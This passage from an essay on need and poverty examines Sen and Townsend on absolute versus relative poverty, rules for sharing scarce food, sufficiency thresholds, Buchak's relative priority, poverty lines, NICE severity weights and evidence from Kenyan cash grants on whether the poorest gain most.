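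His less famous examples are stronger than the one about shoes because they don't depend on anyone's feelings. Where most families own cars, the buses may be poor, so a family without a car may find it harder to travel than it would in a poorer country. If most people have refrigerators, food shops may change in ways that make it harder to live without one. These families are worse off in an absolute sense because their neighbours are rich.

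Sen also pointed out that it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when others in the community could buy two. But if everyone in town sneered at this man and he was ashamed to leave the house, Sen would need a reason to ignore his shame but not that of Smith's labourer. Smith partly avoided the problem by considering only what respectable people of the lowest rank couldn't decently do without, and he didn't count tea, sugar or ale. Wolff, Lamb and Zur-Szpiro (2015), in *A Philosophical Review of Poverty*, observe that Sen doesn't say whether lacking any capability counts as poverty, or only lacking certain ones, or how severe the lack must be. Without answers, we can't say exactly what is wrong with calling the Cadillac buyer poor.

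Sen's case against a purely relative view is more convincing. If being poor just means being badly off compared with other people, poverty can never end, because some people will always be near the bottom. He acknowledged that this isn't true of every relative measure. It is possible, for example, for everyone to have at least 60 per cent of the median income. But such measures still tend to ignore gains and losses that everyone shares. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger spread so widely that a comparison of the poor with everyone else could have missed it. A relief agency that relied only on relative measures might have seen no reason to send more food.

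Townsend conceded none of this in his 1985 reply. *Necessities Laid Bare* (Dunn, 2021) reports his answer that society is always "manufacturing" new needs as it distributes the resources to meet them. If needs grow as fast as incomes, a rise in everyone's income helps nobody. Dunn traces this idea to Wilhelm Schulz, a German writer whom Marx quoted, rather than to Adam Smith, whom Townsend liked to cite. In 1843 Schulz wrote that if output per person rises by a third and a worker's pay stays the same, the worker has become a third poorer. Dunn notes that Schulz probably meant a quarter, since the worker's pay has fallen to three-quarters of its former share of output.

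But the worker's bread feeds him as well as it did before. Schulz's claim can be true only of needs that become more expensive to meet as other people get richer, and some needs don't. Suppose a household must spend 40 units on food and shelter, however much other people have, and a fifth of the average income on taking part in ordinary life. When the average income is 100, its needs cost 60. If everyone's income doubles, they cost 80. The table shows how two households fare under three standards, which all start at 60.

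| Household's income | Fixed standard (stays at 60) | Cost of needs (rises to 80) | 60% of average income (rises to 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 35 to 70 | No longer poor | Still poor | Still poor |
| Rises from 55 to 110 | No longer poor | No longer poor | Still poor |

Sen's view fits the middle column, and so does much of what Townsend said about taking part in community life, as Sen pointed out to him. Their remaining disagreement is about how quickly the cost of meeting needs rises with average income, which is partly a question of fact.

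Sen's approach also draws attention to differences within a society. An old or disabled person may need no more food than anyone else but far more money to travel or to see friends. Ranking groups by income can even put them in the wrong order. Wolff and colleagues report figures from Sen showing that in the 1990s African American men had shorter life expectancies than men in China or the Indian state of Kerala, who were far poorer.

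### What people count as a need

In *Broad, subjective, relative* (2023), Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen asked English speakers what they mean by "basic needs". They registered the plan for each of their three studies beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out only the interesting results.

In the first study, 149 people in Britain and the United States read about someone who lacks an unnamed thing, X. In each of the 13 scenarios, X failed a test that philosophers have proposed for basic needs. In one, for example, going without X did the person no serious harm. Participants then said whether X could still be a basic need. They were divided on whether going without a basic need must cause serious harm. They most firmly rejected the idea that something is a basic need only if nearly everyone needs it, either within one culture or across all of them.

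The second study asked 314 people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Some participants saw statements about what basic needs must or could be like, and only 12 per cent of them chose "Basic needs could not differ from one culture to the next." This is weaker support for Townsend than it seems, because even someone who thinks that food, water and sleep are needs everywhere would have to reject the statement if they thought one culture might have a single extra need. When the question was whether needs actually differ between cultures, 33 per cent said that they don't.

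More than 80 per cent of respondents said that a person's basic needs can depend on what that person believes, yet 90 per cent said that people could be mistaken about their own needs. It is hard to hold both views about the same need. Pölzler and colleagues suggest that people may think only some needs depend on beliefs.

In the third study, 93 people explained the concept of need in their own words. Survival came up in 67 of the answers, flourishing in 31 and a minimal level of well-being in 23. In a related task, 95 people listed whatever came to mind, and all of them named food. Water came next with 84 mentions, while companionship had 22 and love had 20. Pölzler and Hannikainen suspect that people recognise needs by their likeness to typical examples such as water. If so, there may be no simple definition of need, which would be a problem for the ones Barry and Wiggins each offered.

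When the researchers asked participants what they had been thinking of, most named general things such as food or love, not particular dishes. This suggests that most weren't confusing needs with satisfiers and just saying that diets differ. A bigger limitation than this possible confusion is that everyone in the three studies spoke English as a first language, so we can't infer from the results how people in most countries that receive aid understand need.

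A second kind of evidence comes from asking people which goods and activities are necessities. *Poor Britain* (Mack and Lansley, 1985) introduced this method. In its surveys, something counts as a necessity if at least half of respondents say it is one, and poverty means being unable to afford such things. "My kids don't get what other kids get," said one person quoted in the book, who was living on benefits.

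Dunn used surveys of this kind to test whether needs keep pace with income. Median real income in Britain rose by 77 per cent between 1983 and 2012. Of the items that a majority considered necessities in 2012, only the telephone had lacked a majority in an earlier survey, with 43 per cent in 1983. Items more often dropped off the list than joined it. Neither a mobile phone nor internet access had a majority in 2012.

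The lists also vary less between countries than incomes do. Majorities in Benin, Gabon, Liberia and Mali called electricity, a radio and a television necessities, though Britain's income per head in 2012 was more than 30 times Liberia's at the time of the Liberian survey. National wealth does make some difference, since washing machines and refrigerators counted as necessities in the six richest countries Dunn compared but not in the two poorest.

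These surveys fit the middle column of the table better than either of the others, but they are a rough test because they count items without pricing them. Shoes good enough for a job interview may cost more in a rich country, so the list of necessities could stay the same while its total cost rises. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. In a 2007 survey of 28 European countries, only 19 per cent called a colour television a necessity, far fewer than in Mali, and it is hard to believe that this reflects a real difference in need.

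The choice of items also affects the results. Surveys using Mack and Lansley's method showed British poverty rising from 14 per cent in 1983 to 30 per cent in 2012. Dunn and Saunders, in *‘The Rise of Mass Poverty’?*, attribute the rise to changes in the list of possible necessities that researchers showed people, since opinions about what was necessary had stayed fairly stable.

Mack and Lansley interpret the evidence differently, arguing that poverty standards have to rise with prosperity to remain relevant. In their review for Poverty and Social Exclusion, the research project that continued their surveys, they point out that even Kristian Niemietz, a critic of relative measures, accepts that a fridge and an indoor bathroom are necessities in modern Britain. Dunn could agree, because he denies only that needs rise *in proportion* to income. Most of the public seems to agree with him. In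 a 2019 survey he describes in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *On the socialist origins of the concept of “relative poverty”*, only 15 per cent of Conservative voters and 30 per cent of Labour voters accepted a purely relative definition.

Townsend wouldn't have accepted the majority's view of what people need, because he thought society had taught people to expect too little and so to think of need too narrowly. That is possible, and people who have always gone without something may well not miss it. But if Townsend sets aside what people say they need, he has to show in some other way that growth creates needs as fast as it creates income.

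### Dividing food by need

Even when everyone agrees on what people need, "distribute according to need" can mean several things. Marx's slogan "to each according to his needs" was for a society that had overcome scarcity, where each person could have enough. Suppose instead that Rosa is short of 1,000 kilocalories a day, Sam is short of 500, and there are only 600 to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these quantities to compare rules. The last two columns of this table also assume that Rosa's body absorbs only half the energy in her food. In each cell, Rosa's figure comes first.

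| Rule | Shares if both absorb everything | Still short | Shares if Rosa absorbs half | Still short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to need | 400 / 200 | 600 / 300 | 400 / 200 | 800 / 300 |
| Equal remaining shortfalls | 550 / 50 | 450 / 450 | 600 / 0 | 700 / 500 |
| Least total unmet need | Any split without waste | 900 in total | 100 / 500 | 950 / 0 |
| Weighted priority | 550 / 50 | 450 / 450 | 480 / 120 | 760 / 380 |

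Proportional shares give Rosa twice as much food because she needs twice as much, which seems fair, but they also leave her with twice the shortfall. Her share doesn't depend on what the food achieves, so she gets the same 400 kilocalories even when she can use only half of them.

Equalizing shortfalls avoids the first problem, but the food can do much less good when someone is hard to help. If Rosa absorbs half of what she eats, she gets all the food and still ends up hungrier than Sam. If she absorbed only a hundredth, she would still get all of it, and nearly all of it would be wasted. The rule can also lead to levelling down. Suppose both are 450 short and some bread turns up that Rosa is allergic to. Giving it to Sam would make their shortfalls unequal, so a strict version of the rule would require throwing it away.

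Minimising total unmet need is the largest-gain rule applied to food. When both people absorb everything they eat, the rule gives no reason to feed one rather than the other, because each kilocalorie reduces the total by one whoever eats it. When Rosa absorbs less than Sam, he gets everything he needs before she gets anything. She has the greater need but receives the remaining 100 kilocalories only because she absorbs food less well.

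Weighted priority gives more weight to reducing a person's need when that need is greater. In the encyclopedia's version, the weight depends on where each person starts, so a kilocalorie for Rosa counts twice as much as one for Sam. Cutting her shortfall from 1,000 to 900 is then worth as much as cutting his from 500 to 300. If both absorb everything, that version gives Rosa all 600 kilocalories, which leaves her 400 short and Sam 500 short, so he now has the greater need. The solution is to weight each unit separately, as prioritarians do for well-being. In the table, each kilocalorie's weight equals the shortfall that remains. Rosa then gets most of the food in both cases, but Sam gets more when she can use less.

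Weighted priority seems the best of the four rules, since it takes account of both how much people need and how much help can do for them. It still has faults. If two people have the same injury and one is slightly cheaper to treat, it will always favour that person, though tossing a coin would treat them more equally. Curing enough mild headaches will also outweigh someone's kidney transplant, just as enough slightly better lunches could outweigh Ana's gain.

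Nicole Hassoun has proposed ranking policies by the weighted need they relieve and by how many people they help, then combining the two rankings. Her idea is attractive if helping someone even a little shows that person respect. But it makes the headache problem worse, because the people with headaches are the larger group and the second ranking gives their number extra weight.

### Where enough begins

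Roger Crisp deals with the headaches by setting a threshold. Weighted priority applies first to people whose needs are serious enough, and whatever is left goes to minor needs. Harry Frankfurt gives sufficiency a larger role, arguing that what matters morally is that people have enough, not that they have as much as others. This is a form of sufficientarianism, the view that bringing people up to a sufficient level matters most.

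Need is a natural way to set the threshold for having enough. Pölzler and colleagues note that a threshold based on meeting needs for food, water and shelter seems less arbitrary than one set at earning $2 a day or satisfying 30 per cent of one's preferences.

But even with food, the line between having enough and being in need is not very sharp. Someone 50 kilocalories short of a full diet is hardly worse off than someone who has one, and the harm grows gradually as the shortfall does. The line is even harder to draw in medicine, because every new treatment adds to what a sick person can be said to need. Some participants in the studies thought a basic need can include whatever people require to flourish, and by that standard hardly anyone has enough.

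Who gets help can depend entirely on where the line for having enough is set. Suppose a sufficientarian wants as many people as possible to have enough, and has one place to give to Ana, Ben or Cleo. The place would raise Ana from 10 to 14, Ben from 40 to 48 and Cleo from 90 to 95. It goes to Ana if enough is 12, to Ben if enough is 45, and to Cleo if enough is 93. If enough is 30, the place would lift nobody over the line, so this rule gives no reason to help anyone, even though Ana is far below it.

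Counting the people below the line also favours those just below it over those far below it. With 600 kilocalories to share, we can give one person a full diet only by giving Sam the 500 he needs and Rosa the other 100. Sen's measure of poverty avoids this by including how far below the line people are and how unequal their incomes are. It is *P* = *H*[*I* + (1 − *I*)*G*], where *H* is the share of the population who are poor, *I* is their average shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, and *G* is the Gini coefficient of income among the poor, a measure of inequality that is zero when they all have the same income.

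Crossing the line still affects this measure. Suppose the line is 100, a tenth of the population has an income of 50, another tenth has 102, and everyone else has much more. *P* is then 0.05. Now each person at 102 gives 5 to someone at 50, leaving them at 97 and 55. The poorest people have gained and no income has been lost, but *P* rises to about 0.07 because twice as many people are now poor. Most prioritarians would welcome the transfer. Sen doesn't think such a result is necessarily a mistake. If 100 is the income people need to take part in the life of their community, falling below it is a real loss.

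His defence works only if something important happens at the line. Losing the bus fare to work might meet this condition, since a person either gets to work or doesn't, but hunger gets worse by degrees. For needs like hunger, a sufficientarian could replace the line with a band in which extra help gradually matters less. This avoids treating people at 99 and 101 very differently, but it gives up most of what distinguished the view from prioritarianism. A funder would still have to decide where the band begins and ends.

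## How the comparison group changes who counts as worst off

Ana is the worst off of the three candidates only because the other two are Ben and Cleo. If the others were at 5 and 8, she would be the best off. On the priority view, her rank does not affect how much her gain matters.

Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, argues that a person's rank should set the weight instead. Like the egalitarian formula that Nebel and Stefánsson examined, hers lines people up by level and gives more weight to those lower down. Here *w*₁ is the lowest level and *λ*₁ the largest weight:

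- Ordinary priority: *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)
- Relative priority: *λ*₁*w*₁ + *λ*₂*w*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*w*ₙ

She compares a society to a chain. The weakest link matters most to the chain's strength, but strong neighbours don't make that link any weaker. Similarly, Cleo's good fortune doesn't reduce Ana's well-being, but it can affect how much Ana's well-being counts.

Comparing groups of different sizes requires weights that add up to 1. In one of Buchak's examples, the best-off fraction *p* of a group gets a combined weight of *p*². In a group of two, the better-off person has a weight of 1/4 and the worse-off person 3/4. In a group of three, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, from best off to worst off.

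Suppose a policy can leave Ann at 125 and Bob at 200, or Ann at 100 and Bob at 300. A third person, Cecil, fares the same either way.

| Who is in the group | Ann 125, Bob 200 | Ann 100, Bob 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 143.8 | 150.0 |
| Ann, Bob, and Cecil at 150 | 141.7 | 138.9 |
| Ann, Bob, and Cecil at 0 | 63.9 | 66.7 |

The second option gives Bob 100 units more and Ann 25 fewer, so the first option wins only if Ann's well-being counts more than four times as much as Bob's. When the two are alone, hers counts three times as much, so the second option wins. With Cecil between them, it counts five times as much, so the first option wins. If Cecil is below them both, it goes back to three times as much, and the second option wins. On the ordinary view, Cecil adds the same *f*(*w*) to both options and can't affect the choice. Whether or not he is included, a prioritarian who uses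 square roots or logarithms picks the second option, and one who uses −1/*w* picks the first.

It seems odd that Cecil should matter. He could live across an ocean that nobody has crossed, as in Parfit's Divided World. Buchak replies that "better" always means better for some set of people. The second option is better for Ann and Bob, whatever happens to Cecil, and the first may be better for all three. She accepts that this leaves open whether a decision-maker should promote the good of a family, a country or humanity.

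In return, her view avoids two problems that ordinary prioritarians face. It doesn't need a zero point, since adding 100 to everyone's level raises every score by 100 and changes no choices. It also explains why most people would treat the severe impairments when there are many patients, but would let a stranger choose either treatment for Otsuka and Voorhoeve's one young adult. A person considered alone has a weight of 1 however her life goes, and the worse off get extra weight only when other people are involved.

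One objection is that hunger and agony seem urgent in themselves, even if nobody is better off. Buchak answers that a daily sandwich does far more for a starving man than for a well-fed one, so any theory will favour giving it to the starving man. To test her view, we have to imagine a change that would do the well-fed man as much good as the sandwich does the starving man, perhaps curing an ailment and greatly raising his pay. She finds it hard to believe that this would matter less. Readers who disagree can combine the two views by applying rank weights to *f*(*w*), but they then need a zero point again.

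The choice of group can greatly change how much priority the worse off receive. Suppose a country's people are the poorest tenth of humanity. If the group includes only compatriots, the *p*² weights make a gain for someone in the country's poorer half count three times as much as the same gain for someone in its richer half. If the group includes everyone in the world, it counts only about 1.05 times as much, because both halves are near the bottom of the global ranking. A health minister there who adopted the global ranking would have almost no reason to favour the slums over the suburbs, which seems a serious fault in using relative priority alone.

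### Three poverty lines

Poverty statistics also depend on a choice of comparison group. The World Bank applies one extreme poverty line to every country rather than comparing people with their neighbours. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 a day per person in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. It projected that 808 million people, about a tenth of the world, would be below the new line in 2025. The new line and new data together raised the Bank's count for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million without anyone having become poorer.

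The World Bank's societal poverty line is partly relative. It is $3.00 a day or, if higher, $1.30 plus half the country's median daily income or consumption. For 2015, using earlier versions of both lines, the Bank counted 2.1 billion people in societal poverty and 736 million in extreme poverty.

Many rich countries use a wholly relative poverty line. A common one in Britain is 60 per cent of median household income, adjusted for household size. According to official statistics, 14.3 million people, or 21 per cent of the population, had incomes below it after housing costs in 2023–24.

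The table shows where the three lines would fall in three imaginary countries, in dollars a day.

| Median | Extreme line | Societal line | 60% of median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| $10 | $3.00 | $6.30 | $6.00 |
| $60 | $3.00 | $31.30 | $36.00 |

In the poorest country, the wholly relative line would not count somebody living on $2 a day as poor, which is the kind of mistake Sen warned about. The societal line avoids this mistake by never falling below $3.00. In rich countries, it works much as Townsend would have wanted. If the median doubled from $60 to $120, the line would nearly double too, from $31.30 to $61.30.

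A woman who lives on $33 a day in the richest of these countries is poor by the relative line, but she is just above the societal line and has 11 times the extreme line. In 2021 Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, estimated that 85 per cent of the world's people live on less than $30 a day. Her income therefore puts her roughly in the top sixth of humanity, even though she counts as poor in her own country.

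Her global rank may overstate how well off she is. Price adjustments use a country's average prices, and she may live in a city where rent takes half her income. She may also have to pay for a car or a phone that her counterpart abroad can do without. But she probably has clean water and free schools, which her income doesn't include. Correcting for these differences could move her somewhat up or down, but is unlikely to put her below someone who can't afford enough food.

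### Should compatriots come first?

A government with a fixed budget could help this woman or someone abroad who lives on $3 a day. On the logarithmic model, an extra dollar adds 11 times as much to the well-being of the person abroad. To prefer the woman at home on these figures, the government would have to count her well-being more than 11 times as heavily, even before giving any priority to the worse off. (How much of each dollar turns into a gain for people in poverty is a matter for the next section.)

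Some philosophers argue that fellow citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners because they maintain a shared system. A poor woman pays the taxes and obeys the laws that make her richer neighbours' wealth possible, so she has a claim to a fair share of it. This is a good reason to care about gaps within a country. But it gives weak support to the claims of citizens who are too disabled to contribute, and it may also apply to foreign workers who sew the country's shirts.

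Michael Blake argued in 2001 that because a state forces its members to obey its property and tax laws, it has to justify those laws to each of them, including whoever ends up with least. It doesn't impose these laws on people abroad, so it doesn't owe them the same justification. Blake concludes that relative deprivation matters among people who live under the same state, while absolute deprivation matters everywhere. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Nagel similarly treats equality as a demand among citizens but accepts a humanitarian duty to people in desperate need anywhere. Critics such as Arash Abizadeh reply that states coerce foreigners too, by stopping them at the border.

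Robert Goodin makes a more practical argument in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He says that everyone has duties to everyone, but people fulfill them better when each person has somebody in particular to look after them. Hospitals assign patients to doctors for the same reason, and a doctor who ignores her own patients to wander the wards will probably do harm. But if a patient has no doctor, or a useless one, the other doctors can't excuse themselves by saying he isn't their patient. Goodin draws the same conclusion about refugees. It should also apply to people whose governments are too poor to help them.

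The main argument against favouring compatriots is that nobody chooses where to be born. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who extended Rawls's theory to the whole world, thought that people behind a veil of ignorance shouldn't know their nationality any more than their talents. Rawls disagreed. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that we owe poorer societies only help in establishing decent institutions, and that this duty ends once they have them. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), without relying on a theory of justice, that a starving person's distance from us doesn't make it less important to help them.

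Blake's division seems roughly right. The arguments for favoring compatriots give a government reasons to reduce inequality at home that don't apply abroad. None of them shows that a citizen's moderate hardship matters more than a foreigner's hunger, and Blake, Nagel and Goodin don't claim that it does.

### Losses measured against a person's own prospects

Need can also be relative to what a person could have expected. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England must fund, measures the severity of an illness this way. It counts health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or two years at half of full health. NICE compares the QALYs patients can expect under current care with those that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect.

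*Absolute shortfall* is the number of healthy years a person loses. *Proportional shortfall* is that loss as a share of the healthy years the person would otherwise have had left. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a 20-year-old who would normally live to 80 in full health but, because of a disease, will live only to 70 at half of full health. That leaves 25 healthy years out of 60, so the absolute shortfall is 35 years and the proportional shortfall is 58 per cent.

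The real calculation discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, so a healthy year two decades from now counts for about half. This shrinks children's losses most, because so much of their health lies in the future. NICE multiplies the gains from a treatment by a weight, using whichever shortfall gives the higher one:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 85% |
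| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

This is the *severity modifier*. To see how it treats age, suppose a 5-year-old has 25 discounted healthy years ahead and a 62-year-old has 12.7, figures close to those NICE would use.

| Patient | Healthy years left with the disease | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 52% | 1.2 |
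| Age 62 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 79% | 1 |
| Age 62, sicker | 0.6 | 12.1 | 95% | 1.7 |

The child loses more healthy years than either adult, but a smaller share of the healthy years each had left. If a treatment gave each of them one more healthy year, NICE would value it most in the sicker adult, then in the child. Neither absolute nor proportional shortfall counts past health. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives would probably put the child first, because the adults have already had 62 years and the child only 5.

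The same split appears in the 555 real decisions that Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues examined in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (2025). Absolute shortfall reached 18 only for treatments whose patients were under 20 on average, while proportional shortfall tended to peak soon after 60. Using both measures is politically convenient because the young and the old can each qualify by the one that favours them, but NICE hasn't settled which kind of loss is worse.

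The formula also uses the average prospects for the patient's age and sex, not the patient's own. Wailoo notes that a disease that mostly affects poor people will look more severe than it is, since they tend to die younger. The arithmetic is correct, but using separate life tables for poor people would be unattractive. NICE would then treat their early deaths as smaller losses because poverty had already shortened their lives.

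Budgets strongly influenced the cut-offs. The modifier replaced a rule that favoured life-extending treatments for people close to death, and NICE designed it to displace no more care than the old rule had. NICE's board reviewed it in September 2024, found it was working as intended and left it unchanged. Wailoo and colleagues found it had been roughly cost-neutral. The average weight was 1.125 in 91 decisions made under the modifier, compared with 1.116 when they applied the modifier to 464 earlier decisions.

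That test is about cost, so it can't show that the weights are fair. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports a survey in which 997 people in England and Wales chose their own cut-offs. On average, they set the cut-off for "severe" at a proportional loss of about 50 per cent and for "very severe" at about 65 per cent, far below NICE's 85 and 95. By their standard, both 62-year-olds are in the top category.

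In 2025 NICE commissioned workshops with a smaller group of 30 members of the public, most of whom had not realised that paying for a new treatment displaces other care. Once they understood this, many became more cautious and wanted the modifier used rarely, for highly effective treatments. They also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale. A sliding scale would be an improvement, because at present a patient who loses 94 per cent of her remaining health gets a weight of 1.2 and one who loses 95 per cent gets 1.7.

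NICE planned no immediate changes in response. It is paying for a larger study of public preferences, which began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). In August 2026 NICE did adopt new values for quality of life, which are used to calculate both shortfalls but will probably make little difference to the weights. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava applied the new values to 39 past decisions in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* (2026), and only one weight changed, from 1.7 to 1.2.

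### Goods that depend on having more than others

A year of good health is worth about the same to a person however healthy their neighbours are, but some other goods lose value when more people have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), and compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. A place at the front of a queue is purely positional. A degree is partly positional, because it teaches something useful and also puts its holder ahead of other applicants.

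When people compete for something in fixed supply, gains for the better off create new need among others. Suppose a nurse rents one of the ten flats within walking distance of her hospital for £900 a month. Local engineers get a large pay rise and start offering £1,200. The nurse has to move out and needs a car to get to work. Her job and pay haven't changed, but she is worse off in absolute terms.

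It can also happen without any bidding, when other people's gains change the standard everyone has to meet. If most applicants for an office job have degrees, the employer may stop interviewing people without one, even if the work hasn't changed. Sen's examples of cars and refrigerators work the same way.

Ordinary prioritarians can count all these harms without adopting rank weights. Buchak similarly says that if other people's wealth leaves someone powerless, her powerlessness is already part of how well her own life is going. The nurse's level has fallen, which lowers *f*(*w*). She suffers no such harm if the engineers spend their raise on better food, or if somebody builds more flats.

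Helping the worst off can run into the same limits. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and a charity coaches the weakest applicants for their interviews. Each one who gets a job because of the coaching takes it from somebody else. If the charity coaches all 100 equally well, their ranking stays the same and 80 people still don't get a job. For a utilitarian, coaching that only changes who gets hired is a waste of money if the jobs are worth the same to everyone.

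A prioritarian may still want to pay for the coaching. Suppose a job is worth 8 units, and coaching means it goes to a person at 10 instead of a person at 40. The total stays the same, but the job adds about 0.59 to the sum of logarithms instead of 0.18. Coaching that only changes who gets a job can therefore be worthwhile if it helps people who are worse off than those they displace. If better-trained applicants lead employers to create more jobs, even a utilitarian has a reason to pay.

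The value of an income seems to depend partly on what other people earn. In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Far fewer would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than other people. The questions were hypothetical and the group was unusual, but if the pattern is general, a raise for everyone will help people at the bottom less than its size suggests, while longer holidays for everyone will keep most of their value.

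Positional goods also weaken one of the standard objections to levelling down. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift point out in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) that taking such a good away from people at the top can make people at the bottom better off in absolute terms. If rich applicants could no longer buy interview coaching, some of the jobs would go to people who couldn't have afforded it. Parfit's objection that levelling down benefits nobody doesn't apply here. The case for levelling down is much weaker when the good is also useful in itself. Stopping rich people from learning statistics might improve a few poorer applicants' chances of getting a job, but it would harm everyone who would have relied on the rich people's work.

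## Whether the worst off gain most from help

If the worst off always gained most from help, prioritarians and utilitarians would choose the same recipients. The logarithmic model suggests that the worst off often do gain most from cash, but it leaves out differences in what people can do with a grant. A family with unused land and a grown son can use the money to grow crops, while a widow living alone may only be able to spend it on immediate needs.

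Economists have done much research on how to find the poorest households, but far less on whether those households benefit most from help. The most direct evidence comes from Kenya, in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025).

### Cash grants in western Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people money with no conditions attached, worked with the researchers in Siaya County between 2014 and 2017. They picked villages at random, and in those villages the charity gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof. Better-off families tend to have metal roofs, and 35 to 40 per cent of households qualified. The money arrived by mobile phone in three instalments over eight months and came to about three-quarters of what an average household spends in a year. Households in the other villages received nothing. Interviewers questioned families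 before the payments and again 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start, which left 4,749 eligible households with usable answers. (Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded the charity.)

Nobody can observe how much a particular household gained, because the same household can't both receive the grant and go without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. As Kallus and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, researchers can only predict one person's gain, based on what happened to similar people.

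The Kenyan predictions used 16 facts from each household's first interview, such as its size, whether it kept livestock and how many meals its members had eaten the day before. The researchers used random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits households into smaller groups. One forest predicted how much a household would consume per person without a grant. Another predicted gains by finding groups in which the outcomes of recipients and non-recipients differed most. To keep a household's own outcome from affecting its prediction, the researchers divided the households into five parts and made the predictions for each part using only the other four. They repeated this with 150 different divisions.

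They then called the half with the lowest predicted consumption "most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gains "most impacted", and checked how each half actually fared. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) reported these averages in a working paper with the same title, using dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices, in which the grant was worth $1,871. The halves differ from one outcome to the next.

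| | Most deprived half | Most impacted half |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant | 503 | 911 |
| Household's gain in consumption | 247 | 405 |
| Assets per person without the grant | 53 | 336 |
| Household's gain in assets | 154 | 188 |
| Income per person without the grant | 170 | 323 |
| Household's gain in income | 79 | 94 |

The most deprived half of households consumed 45 per cent less per person than the most impacted half, which gained 64 per cent more. In the published article, only 26 per cent of the households most deprived in consumption were also among the most impacted. If deprivation and gain were unrelated, the figure would be about 50 per cent. For income, the overlap was 45 per cent, so deprivation and gain were almost unrelated.

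People in the two halves consumed about $1.40 and $2.50 a day, so this is a choice between very poor people and slightly less poor ones. It has no bearing on whether to help someone like Cleo.

The difference in gains is also less certain than the difference in deprivation. The most impacted half gained about $159 more in consumption than the most deprived half, but the 95 per cent interval runs from $268 more to $31 less. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that every household gained the same amount of consumption, but did not reject it for assets or income. The evidence that poorer households gained less is therefore reasonably good for consumption and weak for assets and income.

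### How much priority would reverse the result

A planner with enough money for half the households, and no special concern for the poor, would choose the half that would gain most. To see how concern for the poor changes that choice, Haushofer and colleagues scored each person's consumption *c* by (1 − *e*^(−*αc*))/*α*. Like the priority functions, this score rises more and more slowly as consumption grows, and a larger *α* makes it flatten sooner. The curve can represent money doing less for people who have more of it, an extra concern for the worse off, or both.

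The second column illustrates *α* with the certain sum that someone with that attitude to risk would accept instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. The third column, calculated from the formula, shows how much a dollar counts for a person consuming $503 compared with one consuming $911.

| *α* | Certain sum | Weight on the poorer person | Share of most deprived half chosen | Share of most impacted half chosen |
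|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

Experiments in a Nairobi laboratory measured an average *α* of about 0.001. A planner with that *α* would choose a mixed group. The planner would help almost nobody outside the most deprived half only if they valued a dollar for the poorer person about 21 times as much as a dollar for the richer one. Haushofer and colleagues call such preferences "extremely redistributive", which seems fair, since the ratio would be only 3.3 even with the utility function −1/*c*.

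These shares changed a great deal before publication. In the working paper, even a planner with an *α* of 0.015 chose only 36 per cent of the most deprived half. The published figure is 96 per cent, so someone with extreme priorities can now defend the usual practice of seeking out the poorest.

In the working paper, the planner also had to fund one whole half or the other, and switched to the most deprived half at an *α* of about 0.012. That figure is hard to reconcile with the revised shares. The average gains differ by a factor of 1.64, so on averages alone the planner should switch once a dollar in the most deprived half counts 1.64 times as much, which takes an *α* only slightly above 0.001. Logarithms give a factor of 1.81, which would put the most deprived half a little ahead. This calculation is rough because each half contains very different households, but it suggests that a person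 with ordinary views would find the two halves nearly equal and would do better by choosing some households from each.

Haushofer and colleagues also studied how villagers in Indonesia had ranked their neighbours for a small cash grant. The rankings fitted an *α* of about 0.0004, a weaker preference for the poor than a typical Nairobi attitude to risk would imply. But the villagers gave 47 to 60 per cent more weight to households headed by widows, whatever their consumption. When the researchers applied this extra weight to the Kenyan data, the planner chose 50 per cent of the most deprived half and 69 per cent of the most impacted. The estimates assume that the villagers expected everyone to gain equally. If they were thinking about who would use the money well, they may have cared more about poverty than the estimated *α* implies.

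### Gains per household and gains per person

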